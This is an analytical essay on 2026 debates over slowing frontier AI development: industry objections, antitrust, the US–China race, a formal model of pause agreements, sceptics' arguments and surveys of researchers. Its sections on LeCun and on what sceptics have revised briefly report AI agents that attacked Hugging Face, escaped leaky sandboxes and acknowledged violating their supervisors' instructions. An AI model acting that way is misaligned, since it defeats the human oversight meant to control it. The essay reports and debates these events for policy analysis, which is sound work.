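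A company can also rewrite its own commitments, such as those in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, when the threshold approaches. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the company in 2026 abandoned promises to pause unsafe development and removed key tripwires for recursive self-improvement. A contract or law would be harder to change unilaterally, but legislators would also find it harder to correct a mistaken threshold.

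### Zuckerberg's objection to coordination

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues that each AI laboratory has the responsibility, incentive and ability to move at a safe pace by itself, partly because it faces "significant liability" for harm (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). Meta delayed its Muse agent for several months to make it safe, without first asking its rivals to wait. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can", according to *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

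The Muse delay is good evidence that a company can hold back a product on its own. An unsafe agent would harm Meta's customers, who could leave or sue. But liability deters less as the possible harm grows, because a company cannot pay out more than it is worth and nobody can sue after human extinction. When companies race to build self-improving AI internally, customers also have nothing to complain about until something goes wrong.

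Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* describes the companies' situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which none wants to slow down without some assurance that the others will not take advantage. Investors add to the pressure, and AI shares fell in the days after Amodei's essay. Zuckerberg's argument works for dangers that mainly harm the company that creates them. For other dangers, anyone relying on it has to explain why a company would give up its lead to protect people who are not its customers.

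He also suggests that companies devote most of their computing power to serving users instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement. If every company did that, capabilities would grow more slowly, so Zuckerberg and Amodei disagree more about how to achieve the right speed than about what that speed is.

### The antitrust objection

In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They allege that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Constantin (2026), in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence*, notes that the allegation closely resembles Zuckerberg's reasons for staying out.

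American antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Saying similar things in public is not in itself an agreement, so the plaintiffs need other evidence of one. But if the companies did agree, a good motive would not necessarily protect them. In 1978 a society of professional engineers told the US Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was the problem and ruled against the engineers.

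The legal worry also has a practical basis, because a slowdown agreed by the leading companies could keep smaller rivals behind them and prices high. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it.

The objection applies much more to a private agreement to limit progress than to the other remedies. Competitors may lawfully petition the government together, as the employees did in *Pacing the Frontier*. A company also makes no agreement with its rivals when it lets evaluators work in its offices or obeys a limit Congress sets on the pace of progress. For a private agreement, Amodei's insistence on government support is safer than OpenAI's willingness to proceed without it.

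### The charge that Anthropic races while it warns

On 18 November 2026 the Future of Life Institute announced a statement condemning Anthropic. The signatories, who include the psychologist Steven Pinker, Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf and several Nobel laureates, call on people to "reject its reckless bid for technological dominance". Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, accuses the company of warning about recursive self-improvement in public while presenting it to investors as a competitive advantage. The institute cites Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, in which the company discloses that Claude writes more than 90 per cent of its own code.

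Amodei's defence is what he calls a race to the top, in which a leading company that adopts a good safety practice attracts employees and customers, and its rivals copy the practice to compete. He concedes that leading also speeds up the field, and writes that Anthropic has given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead several times for its mission.

This defence depends on rivals copying Anthropic's precautions faster than Anthropic's progress makes them hurry. The evidence is mixed. OpenAI quickly matched the promise to embed evaluators, but the doubling in speed that METR estimated was in Anthropic's own models.

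Suppose that every charge is true. That would be a reason to distrust Anthropic's voluntary promises, but it would not make embedded evaluators or a legal speed limit a worse idea. If anything it would strengthen the case for binding rules. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, draws that conclusion himself: he wants Anthropic to stop pursuing recursive self-improvement immediately and to push for legislation that makes its competitors stop too. Amodei also wants legislation. Their main disagreement is about what Anthropic should do before it passes. (What a leader's motives reveal about the truth of a warning is a separate matter, which comes up later.)

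### The China objection

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, says the United States cannot pause because China will not. A few days before Amodei's essay, he said that if China pulled away in AI, "then nothing else would matter", according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). The Chinese government has given his argument some support. Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Scoop* that its foreign ministry pushed back on the American companies' calls to slow down and warned against "fear-mongering".

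This is a serious objection to a large slowdown by the United States alone. It is a weak objection to evaluators, incident reports or published risk assessments, which slow a laboratory somewhat but not enough to lose a lead of several months. It also does not fully justify racing, because an American AI that escaped control would be dangerous whether or not China was behind. Altman similarly writes that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

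The US and Chinese governments have taken small steps together. By November they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They made no commitment to slow down (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). An alert channel helps when a government wants to report an accident, but it would not reveal a secret training programme, which each side would fear most during a pause.

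### When a mutual pause could hold

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has built a formal model of this problem. It has two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. Its numbers are illustrative, and several come from the AI Futures Project's judgements.

Suppose first that the leader stops alone. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up ideas from the leader. As it gets closer it has less left to copy, so it slows down. If its own research proceeds at a steady speed, the time it needs to catch up is

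T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

where G is the gap in capability when the leader stops, δ is the rate at which copying closes the remaining gap each month, and a is the speed of the follower's own research. In Gan's main example, which also lets research accelerate, copying supplies 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress and it needs 12 months to catch up. A follower that copied nothing would need only six. A six-month lead may therefore buy up to a year, but only against a rival that depends heavily on copying.

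The benefit of a pause depends heavily on how the leader uses that year. In the example, the probability of catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race. A 12-month pause by the leader reduces it to 29 per cent if the leader moves its research computing into safety work, but only to 71 per cent if all its computing power goes to customers, which is an extreme version of Zuckerberg's suggestion. A monthly ceiling on the leader's own risk instead raises the global probability to 97 per cent, because it slows the leader late in development and lets the follower catch up when both have their most dangerous systems.

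If both countries pause, neither falls behind, but each is tempted to cheat. Gan gives each country 2.5 points if both comply and 1 point if both race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2, and its victim gets 0.6. If inspectors find the secret programme in time, the victim restarts and both countries get the 1 point for racing. Cheating no longer gives an advantage once the inspectors have about a 32 per cent chance of finding it in time, because the cheat's expected score is then 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or roughly the 2.5 it would get by complying.

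The longer the pause lasts, the less time inspectors have to catch a secret programme, because both countries keep installing chips and a programme that starts later runs faster. The follower would need 12 months to overtake the frozen leader if it cheated on the first day, 8.6 months if it began after a year and 5.7 months if it began after two. Inspectors therefore have to search harder, and eventually the inspections cost more than the pause is worth. In the main example this happens after 18.9 months, but small changes to the inputs move that date a lot.

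| Change to Gan's example of a 36-month pause | How long the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8 months, after which too little of the pause remains for cheating to succeed |
| Inspection costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 months |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 months |
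| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and copies nothing | It cannot start |

Plan A needs a 60-month pause. The model does not rule this out, but it suggests that the negotiators would need cheap inspections and probably a limit on new chips. Chip growth shortens the time available, so a treaty that froze computing power would remove the main reason for the agreement to fail.

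The dates should not be read as forecasts. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of inspection, and writes that there is no evidence to guide some of these values. In the model, being overtaken even briefly also counts as a decisive defeat. Yet in the main example, a leader that waited the full 36 months while the follower cheated would still reach the final stage first. If all that matters is who finishes first, the follower has much less reason to cheat.

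The estimated benefit rests on another strong assumption, that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. Under that assumption, a 24-month mutual pause lowers the probability of catastrophe to 7 per cent. If the follower instead continues its own dangerous development, the probability is 79 per cent.

The threat to restart must also be believable. The governments in the main example expect a race to be less deadly than the AI Futures Project does. When Gan gives them the higher estimate, the leader would at first rather let the follower cheat than join a race that will probably end in catastrophe, and the follower knows it. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, so the threat becomes believable after about six months. But by month 10.4 the inspections have become too expensive, so the agreement can hold for a little over four months.

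## The case against letting the concern steer policy

Gan's model starts from an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe if both countries race. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that such a number can only be a guess, though they do not claim that the risk is zero. In their view, a democratic government should not limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject.

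Other sceptics go further. Yann LeCun thinks the danger itself is imaginary, and some AI ethics researchers think talk of extinction does harm by drawing attention away from problems AI already causes.

### Three ways to justify a probability

A forecaster can defend a probability with past frequencies, a tested theory or a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these can justify a probability of extinction caused by AI.

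Insurers estimate a driver's risk by counting past accidents among similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. The less similar the cases are, the less useful the count is. A Greek exit from the eurozone had no exact precedent in 2015, but a forecaster could treat it as another failed negotiation or another withdrawal from an international agreement. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. None of these includes a case in which somebody built a superintelligence or lost control of one, which are the events in doubt.

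A tested theory can make up for missing cases. Nobody has watched an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how impacts become rarer as their energy rises. AI has had smaller incidents, such as the Hugging Face attack, but no known law connects an agent that hacks one company with an agent that defeats every attempt to stop it. The nearest thing to a theory is a set of calculations which assume that a machine would need about as much computation as a human brain to match it. Even if these calculations were right, they would only help to predict when such a machine might arrive, not whether people could control it.

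Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the remaining basis for trusting a forecast, the forecaster's record, shows almost nothing about how well someone judges very rare events. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, a person with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, gave 0.38 per cent. On Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, that record is little reason to prefer the superforecasters' estimate.

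They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one of them never goes below a floor of 1 per cent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the floor matters for only one event in a hundred, and costs little even there. For a floor of ε, the cautious forecaster's average score is worse by about ε² under the logarithmic scoring rule and by about ε³ under the Brier score, which averages squared errors. Luck moves an average over N questions by about √(0.1/N). For the difference to stand out from luck, N must be in the region of

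1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score, or 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score.

With ε = 0.01, that is a hundred million or a trillion questions. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate every remote danger and still have an excellent record.

This exercise makes the task harder than necessary, because the two forecasters answer different questions and few of the questions concern rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1 per cent chance to each of 300 unrelated events that almost never happen. If the forecast were right, about three of them should occur, and the chance that none would is 0.99³⁰⁰, or roughly 5 per cent. A few hundred well-chosen questions would therefore expose someone who says 1 per cent when the truth is one in a million. Exposing someone who says one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 questions. The more serious difficulty is that skill at judging rare floods or coups is poor evidence of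 skill at judging machines that nobody has built.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They leave aside reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom, whereas supporters of a ban think it falls on developers.

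The AI companies have not supplied a better basis for estimating the risk. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that at a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say how big the risk is.

### Declining to estimate is also a bet

Narayanan and Kapoor write that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, which they consider unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. A reader commented beneath their essay that uncertainty is a problem for this claim too. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that a restriction would raise it.

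In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price replies more generally that doing nothing is one of the options, so people who have to choose must work with whatever rough probabilities experts can give them. NASA faced this problem with the space shuttle. Nobody had run large trials, and its managers aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, so the engineers' rough guess was a far better guide than the official target. But the engineers were judging a machine they had built and tested, and Price accepts that the link between the experts and the danger is less direct for AI.

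Governments also act on other risks that they cannot measure. They pay for hotlines and early warning systems, for example, although two nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war. Narayanan and Kapoor would distinguish that risk from catastrophic misalignment, which they call "speculative" in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the matter. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor think nuclear war is different because its probability depends on how events unfold, which more observation will not reveal.

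This is a good reason to pay for research before doing anything drastic, but a weaker reason to let development continue at full speed in the meantime. The astronomers had seven years, and their asteroid did not grow while they measured it. If research can show whether the danger is real, time for research is valuable, and the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* wanted the option to gain that time.

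The two sides therefore disagree about what a government should do by default when nobody can give it a reliable number. (How far the size of a possible loss can make up for a low probability is a question for later.)

### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is resilience, which means making society better at absorbing harm whatever its cause. They emphasise in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They expect AI to matter as much as the industrial revolution did, and to spread through the economy gradually.

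Phishing shows how resilience works. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, so training a model to refuse will either block honest users or miss the criminals. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training stop the attack later on, whoever wrote the message. Similarly, companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders whether or not the buyer had help from an AI.

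Most of the policies Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would help under almost any future. These include early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, transparency rules for developers and more technical expertise in government. A supporter of the case-by-case position would accept nearly all of them. But Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend open release of models and more competition between developers, which they acknowledge would make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise pursuing these two policies cautiously and being ready to change course, so this part of their programme depends on their view of AI being right.

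In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue against "extraordinary" interventions. An intervention is extraordinary to the extent that it acts before anyone has demonstrated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. In the 1990s, for example, the American government imposed export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations removed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that restricting access to powerful models achieves little, because openly available models are only months behind.

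California's reporting law is hardly extraordinary by this standard. The Sanders–Casar bill would act before harm occurs, but it would go through Congress in the normal way. The test about responsibility suits misuse better than loss of control, because restricting the developer punishes the wrong party when a criminal misuses a model, but the right one when the developer's own system escapes.

Resilience works best against attackers whose abilities are roughly known. A hospital can patch its software against this year's hacking tools, but how it could prepare for an opponent cleverer than all its defenders is much less clear. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that defenders will have advanced AI too, and can examine the internals of a suspect system. That would help a great deal if defenders could trust their own AI, but whether they could is in dispute. They also admit that resilience requires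 many agencies to legislate, spend and cooperate, and that the US federal government is bad at this.

### LeCun on dominance and design

LeCun disputes the mechanism by which AI would supposedly become dangerous. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he argues that AI never had to evolve, so it never developed the survival instinct that makes animals want to dominate others. In January 2024, he told TIME that the idea of AI as an existential risk was "preposterous".

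He is right that nothing in a computer program guarantees a lust for power, but the concern does not require one, because staying switched on and gathering resources are useful for almost any goal. The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke in despite having no evolutionary past.

LeCun also thinks present methods are a dead end. In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) wrote that "we are nowhere near human-level AI today", and pointed out that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours and that any house cat can plan complex actions. He argued that AI systems lacked common sense, a working model of the physical world and the ability to plan. His preferred design would plan its actions to fulfil a set objective and would, he wrote, be safe "by design, not by fine-tuning".

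Recent progress has made the first half of this argument less reassuring. The comparisons with teenagers and cats are about physical skill and quick learning, but agents that lack such physical skill have since broken into several organisations' servers. The second half does not rely on AI staying weak. According to *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, LeCun accepts that machines will eventually surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent. He expects engineers to build them safely. But the leading companies are building language models rather than his design, so its safety would not protect anyone if those models turn out to be more powerful than he expects.

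LeCun has not changed his mind. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he attributes the Hugging Face attack to bad engineering. He says the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do", and the sandboxes (the sealed environments meant to contain them) were "leaky and horribly designed". He may well be right about the sandboxes, but it is harder to accept that the agents did what they were asked, since they told one another that they were violating what their supervisors had asked. LeCun adds that many AI laboratories lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. If so, that is a good argument for letting outsiders, such as embedded evaluators, inspect them.

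### Physical limits and natural checkpoints

In *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in the magazine Noema, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues ask how an AI could physically cause human extinction. One species can drive another extinct by competing with it for resources, hunting it or changing its environment. They argue that AI does not compete with people for resources, because people supply its electricity and chips. It cannot hunt, and people decide how much energy it uses. A superintelligence would presumably recognise that it needed people and try to preserve them.

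To do without people, an AI would need automated mines, shipping, power stations and chip factories. Robotics is advancing much more slowly than software, so automating all this would take a long time. Richards and colleagues call each major step a natural checkpoint, at which people would notice the danger and could intervene.

This objection is strong against scenarios in which an AI exterminates everyone soon after it becomes clever, but weaker against loss of control. An AI that depended on human workers would have a reason to keep them alive but not to obey them, and colonial powers also depended on the people they ruled. The objection also does not cover misuse, because a group that releases a pathogen does not need robots and may not care what happens to its computers afterwards.

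A checkpoint is also useful only if somebody is prepared to stop there. Companies will automate mines and power stations to save money, and each step will look like ordinary business. Richards and colleagues assume that "we will know in advance" when the risk is becoming credible, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny. One way to test that assumption would be to turn the checkpoints into if-then commitments that require a named authority to act when, say, a country builds autonomous weapons of mass destruction.

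The argument about mines and robots still largely holds despite advances in language models. But its checkpoints are mostly physical, and an AI that speeds up AI research does not go through any of them.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

A different objection would apply even if the danger were real. AI already reproduces social biases, spreads misinformation and helps people make pornographic deepfakes, and critics say that talk of extinction diverts attention from these harms. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made this case in Scientific American in 2023, and a Nature editorial that year urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". (The editorial also suspected that such talk suits technology companies, a charge about motives that comes up later.)

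Richards and colleagues give the fullest version of this argument. They point out that governments can pass only so many laws each year, and that funders' money and people's attention are also limited. A rule against open models, written to stop a rogue AI, might also make it harder to prevent monopolies. Critics have continued to make the argument as AI has advanced. After Coxon's resignation, Sinha (2026) complained in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" public and policy discussion of AI, as seemed to happen at least once a year. Only 3 per cent of the AI researchers surveyed by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, named existential risk as their main worry.

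*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested part of this claim on 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Each group read five headlines with short introductions about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group that read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed only in content. All participants then rated what AI was capable of causing and, in the later experiments, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how serious it would be.

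The table shows how people who read the existential headlines differed from the control group. The p-values are adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested, and a value below 0.05 conventionally counts as significant.

| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Difference | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
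| | Third, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one result supports the distraction claim. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, which just missed statistical significance. The larger third experiment did not reproduce this. Judging by its unadjusted p-value, a fall of more than about 0.2 points would be outside its margin of error. People in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

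The experiments are good evidence that a member of the public can worry about both long-term and present risks, but they are much weaker evidence about legislators and funders. A participant could give every danger a high rating without giving anything up, whereas a minister who spends an hour on superintelligence cannot spend it on deepfakes. Reading five headlines is also much less exposure than months of news coverage. Hoes was careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. A direct test would compare what parliaments and research funders did before and after a wave of warnings.

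Warnings of extinction may not even be a good way to get the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that these warnings have failed to mobilise people for long, and that public concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. They wrote before Coxon's resignation, so the pattern may have changed.

Whether the two causes compete also depends on the remedy. Incident reports, outside audits and protection for whistleblowers help with biased hiring software as well as with rogue agents. A superintelligence treaty would take years of diplomacy and do nothing about deepfakes. The distraction objection is therefore a reason to prefer remedies that address both kinds of risk. Price similarly asks why people should not care about both and regulate them together.

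### What sceptics have revised

Progress in AI does not much affect the argument about probabilities, because forecasters still have no past extinctions to count. The claim that attention is limited does not depend on capabilities either. Claims about what AI systems can do have held up less well. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that agents trained to maximise a single objective over a long period, like the racing-game agent that went round in circles, would be more ineffective than dangerous in the open-ended real world. OpenAI may not have trained its agents in exactly that way, but the Hugging Face attack makes this prediction hard to maintain.

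They have changed their view of cyberattacks somewhat. In 2025 they wrote that AI tools for finding software flaws tended to favour defenders, and that restricting them would be counterproductive unless the balance changed. In 2026 they wrote that AI might upset that balance, and that hospitals, schools and power grids would be at real risk. They added that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, though they still think resilience matters more.

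The liveliest dispute is now about recursive self-improvement. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, calls it a "rhetorical crutch" for companies that have no idea how to build a superintelligence. Lambert (2026), another sceptic, argues in *Lossy self-improvement* that AI is improving AI research but that this will not lead to a sudden takeoff. This position is more durable because it is compatible with evidence that AI speeds up research. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, similarly distinguishes the direction of change in AI from its speed and scale.

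In a September 2026 post about Anthropic's figures on automation, Narayanan argued that handing tasks to AI is several steps away from faster progress, and further still from an intelligence explosion. He cites software engineering as a precedent, where many teams now let AI write nearly all their code but deliver products only moderately faster and still need people. He expects AI to take over every task that someone can specify, leaving people with the work between those tasks.

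METR estimated in November that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, mostly because of AI assistance. For at least one company, this is evidence, though not strong evidence, against Narayanan's claim that automation need not mean faster progress. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the most useful evidence, and METR itself described the uncertainty as substantial. A doubling is also compatible with Lambert's view, since research can speed up once and then hit a limit.

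Narayanan's position on policy has shifted more than his forecast. In July, he said in *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) that the normal-technology framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern, a possibility he took seriously but did not worry much about. In the September post, he wrote that a fully closed loop, in which AI improves itself without people, could end human control over the process. He called such a loop a better target for regulation than computing thresholds or superintelligence.

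Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier told governments to reject restrictions on AI development, and a rule against closed-loop self-improvement would be one. It would also target much the same thing as Casar's "skinny bill". Narayanan values human oversight of AI research whether or not its absence would lead to catastrophe, so his support for such a rule did not depend on a probability of extinction.

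## How many experts share the concern

Two well-known surveys, each covering thousands of researchers, measured concern about catastrophic AI risk in different ways. In one, between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction. In the other, 3 per cent named existential risk as their greatest worry. These figures could both be true of the same people, since a researcher can give such an outcome a 10 per cent chance and still worry more about something else.

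### The probability researchers give

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the first survey, which the research group AI Impacts ran from 5 to 24 October 2023. The researchers invited everyone they could reach who had recently published in six leading outlets for AI research, about 20,000 people. Of these, 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15 per cent.

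Participants first had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100 per cent between five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. AI Impacts also randomly assigned each participant one of three questions about extinction. In the first, participants estimated the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The second gave the cause as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third repeated the first but covered only the next 100 years.

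| Outcome | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming such machines exist | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, because people cannot control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The median answer is highest for loss of control, even though loss of control is only one way AI could end humanity and so cannot be likelier than all the ways together. This is probably because people like round numbers. Once more than half of a group answers 10 per cent or above, the median can jump from 5 to 10, and here that share rose only from 47 to 51 per cent. Chance alone could produce a gap this small between two random groups of this size. The 2022 survey had the same pattern, so the wording may have some effect,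 but a much smaller one than the doubled median suggests.

The means are higher than the medians because some researchers gave very high answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a mean of 16.2 per cent for the first extinction question. One article may therefore report 5 per cent (the median) and another 16 per cent (the mean) from the same data.

Grace and colleagues found that 68 per cent of participants thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48 per cent of these optimists still gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad one. A researcher can therefore expect AI to turn out well and still share the concern. Senior researchers gave much the same answers as junior ones.

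Between 2022 and 2023, the share of researchers who gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome fell from 48 to 38 per cent. Over the same period, their forecast for machines that can do every task moved 13 years earlier. They evidently did not treat faster progress as a reason for more alarm, at least in the year after ChatGPT's launch.

Results varied widely in the earlier surveys that Grace and colleagues review. In 2019, the median estimate among 524 machine learning researchers was a 2 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. In 2022, 36 per cent of 327 computational linguistics researchers agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Someone who thinks such a catastrophe has a 3 per cent chance may not call it plausible, and would then count as unworried.

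The exact percentages deserve little trust. Some participants in the 2023 survey gave 2047 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of being able to do every task. Others, who were asked about every occupation, gave a date 69 years later, 2116, though the two events are nearly the same. Katja Grace, who led the survey, told New Scientist that the "general belief in a non-minuscule risk" was much more telling than the exact figure, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim*. That is a sensible reading, because the survey shows that AI researchers do not dismiss the danger but cannot show whether it is 2 per cent or 10.

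### The worry researchers name first

The 3 per cent comes from a survey that O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. They published this analysis in March 2026. They wrote to 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. They reported a response rate of 7.6 per cent. They asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted 3,718 replies into 51 categories, placing some replies in more than one.

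Existential risk accounted for 3.4 per cent of the replies, and alignment and control for a further 4.0 per cent. Three smaller categories are also close to the concern: advanced AI (2.0 per cent), unspecified fears about safety (1.6 per cent) and disempowerment (1.0 per cent). Counting all five categories, about 12 per cent of researchers named something related to the concern, though the true total may be lower because some replies fell into several categories.

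No other worry dominated. Malicious use came first with only 10.6 per cent, while misinformation had 8.8 per cent and the effect on jobs 7.1 per cent. Every share was small because people could name only one worry out of dozens, so the 4.0 per cent for privacy doesn't mean that the other 96 per cent of AI researchers think privacy is safe.

This is why the 3 per cent and 38 per cent figures do not conflict. Most homeowners would probably name the mortgage or the roof as their biggest worry about the house, and most also insure it against fire. Similarly, a researcher might think AI has a 10 per cent chance of ending humanity some day and is certain to spread false information this year. If false information is the researcher's greatest worry, he or she belongs to the 38 per cent in the first survey but not to the 3 per cent in the second.

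Both patterns also appear within the AI Impacts survey. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 of their participants how much concern each of 11 possible developments deserved over the next thirty years. False information, such as deepfakes, came first, and 86 per cent thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh when ranked by extreme concern. The two headline figures therefore differ mostly because they come from different questions, and they would probably still differ if one group of researchers answered both.

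It is still puzzling that someone would give extinction a 10 per cent chance and worry more about deepfakes. In *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that even a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone should be "an obvious cause for extreme alarm". One explanation is that the danger seems far off. Participants in the 2023 survey expected human-level machines to be decades away, and although 54 per cent rated the alignment problem as very important or among the most important in the field, they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. Another explanation is that many people answer "5 per cent" when they mean that they cannot rule something out, in which case the surveys measure uncertainty more than settled fear.

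The UCL team goes further and concludes that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. The answers on benefits fit this conclusion, since 87 per cent thought the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks and only 9 per cent thought the risks were greater. But 51 per cent also agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a person, is inevitable. Of those who agreed, 5 per cent named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1 per cent of those who disagreed. A researcher who expects AGI and worries most about fraud may see AI as a normal technology, or may just be thinking about the next few years.

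### The dispute over framing

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his criticism that many of the survey's questions start from the viewpoint of people who already worry about existential risk. He also objected that some questions assume machines will eventually surpass people at everything, which not every researcher accepts.

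The objection about the assumption is correct for the general question, which produced the 38 per cent. But the three questions about extinction do not make that assumption, and they produced higher shares, from 41 to 51 per cent. The assumption therefore did not create the result, though the survey may have other flaws.

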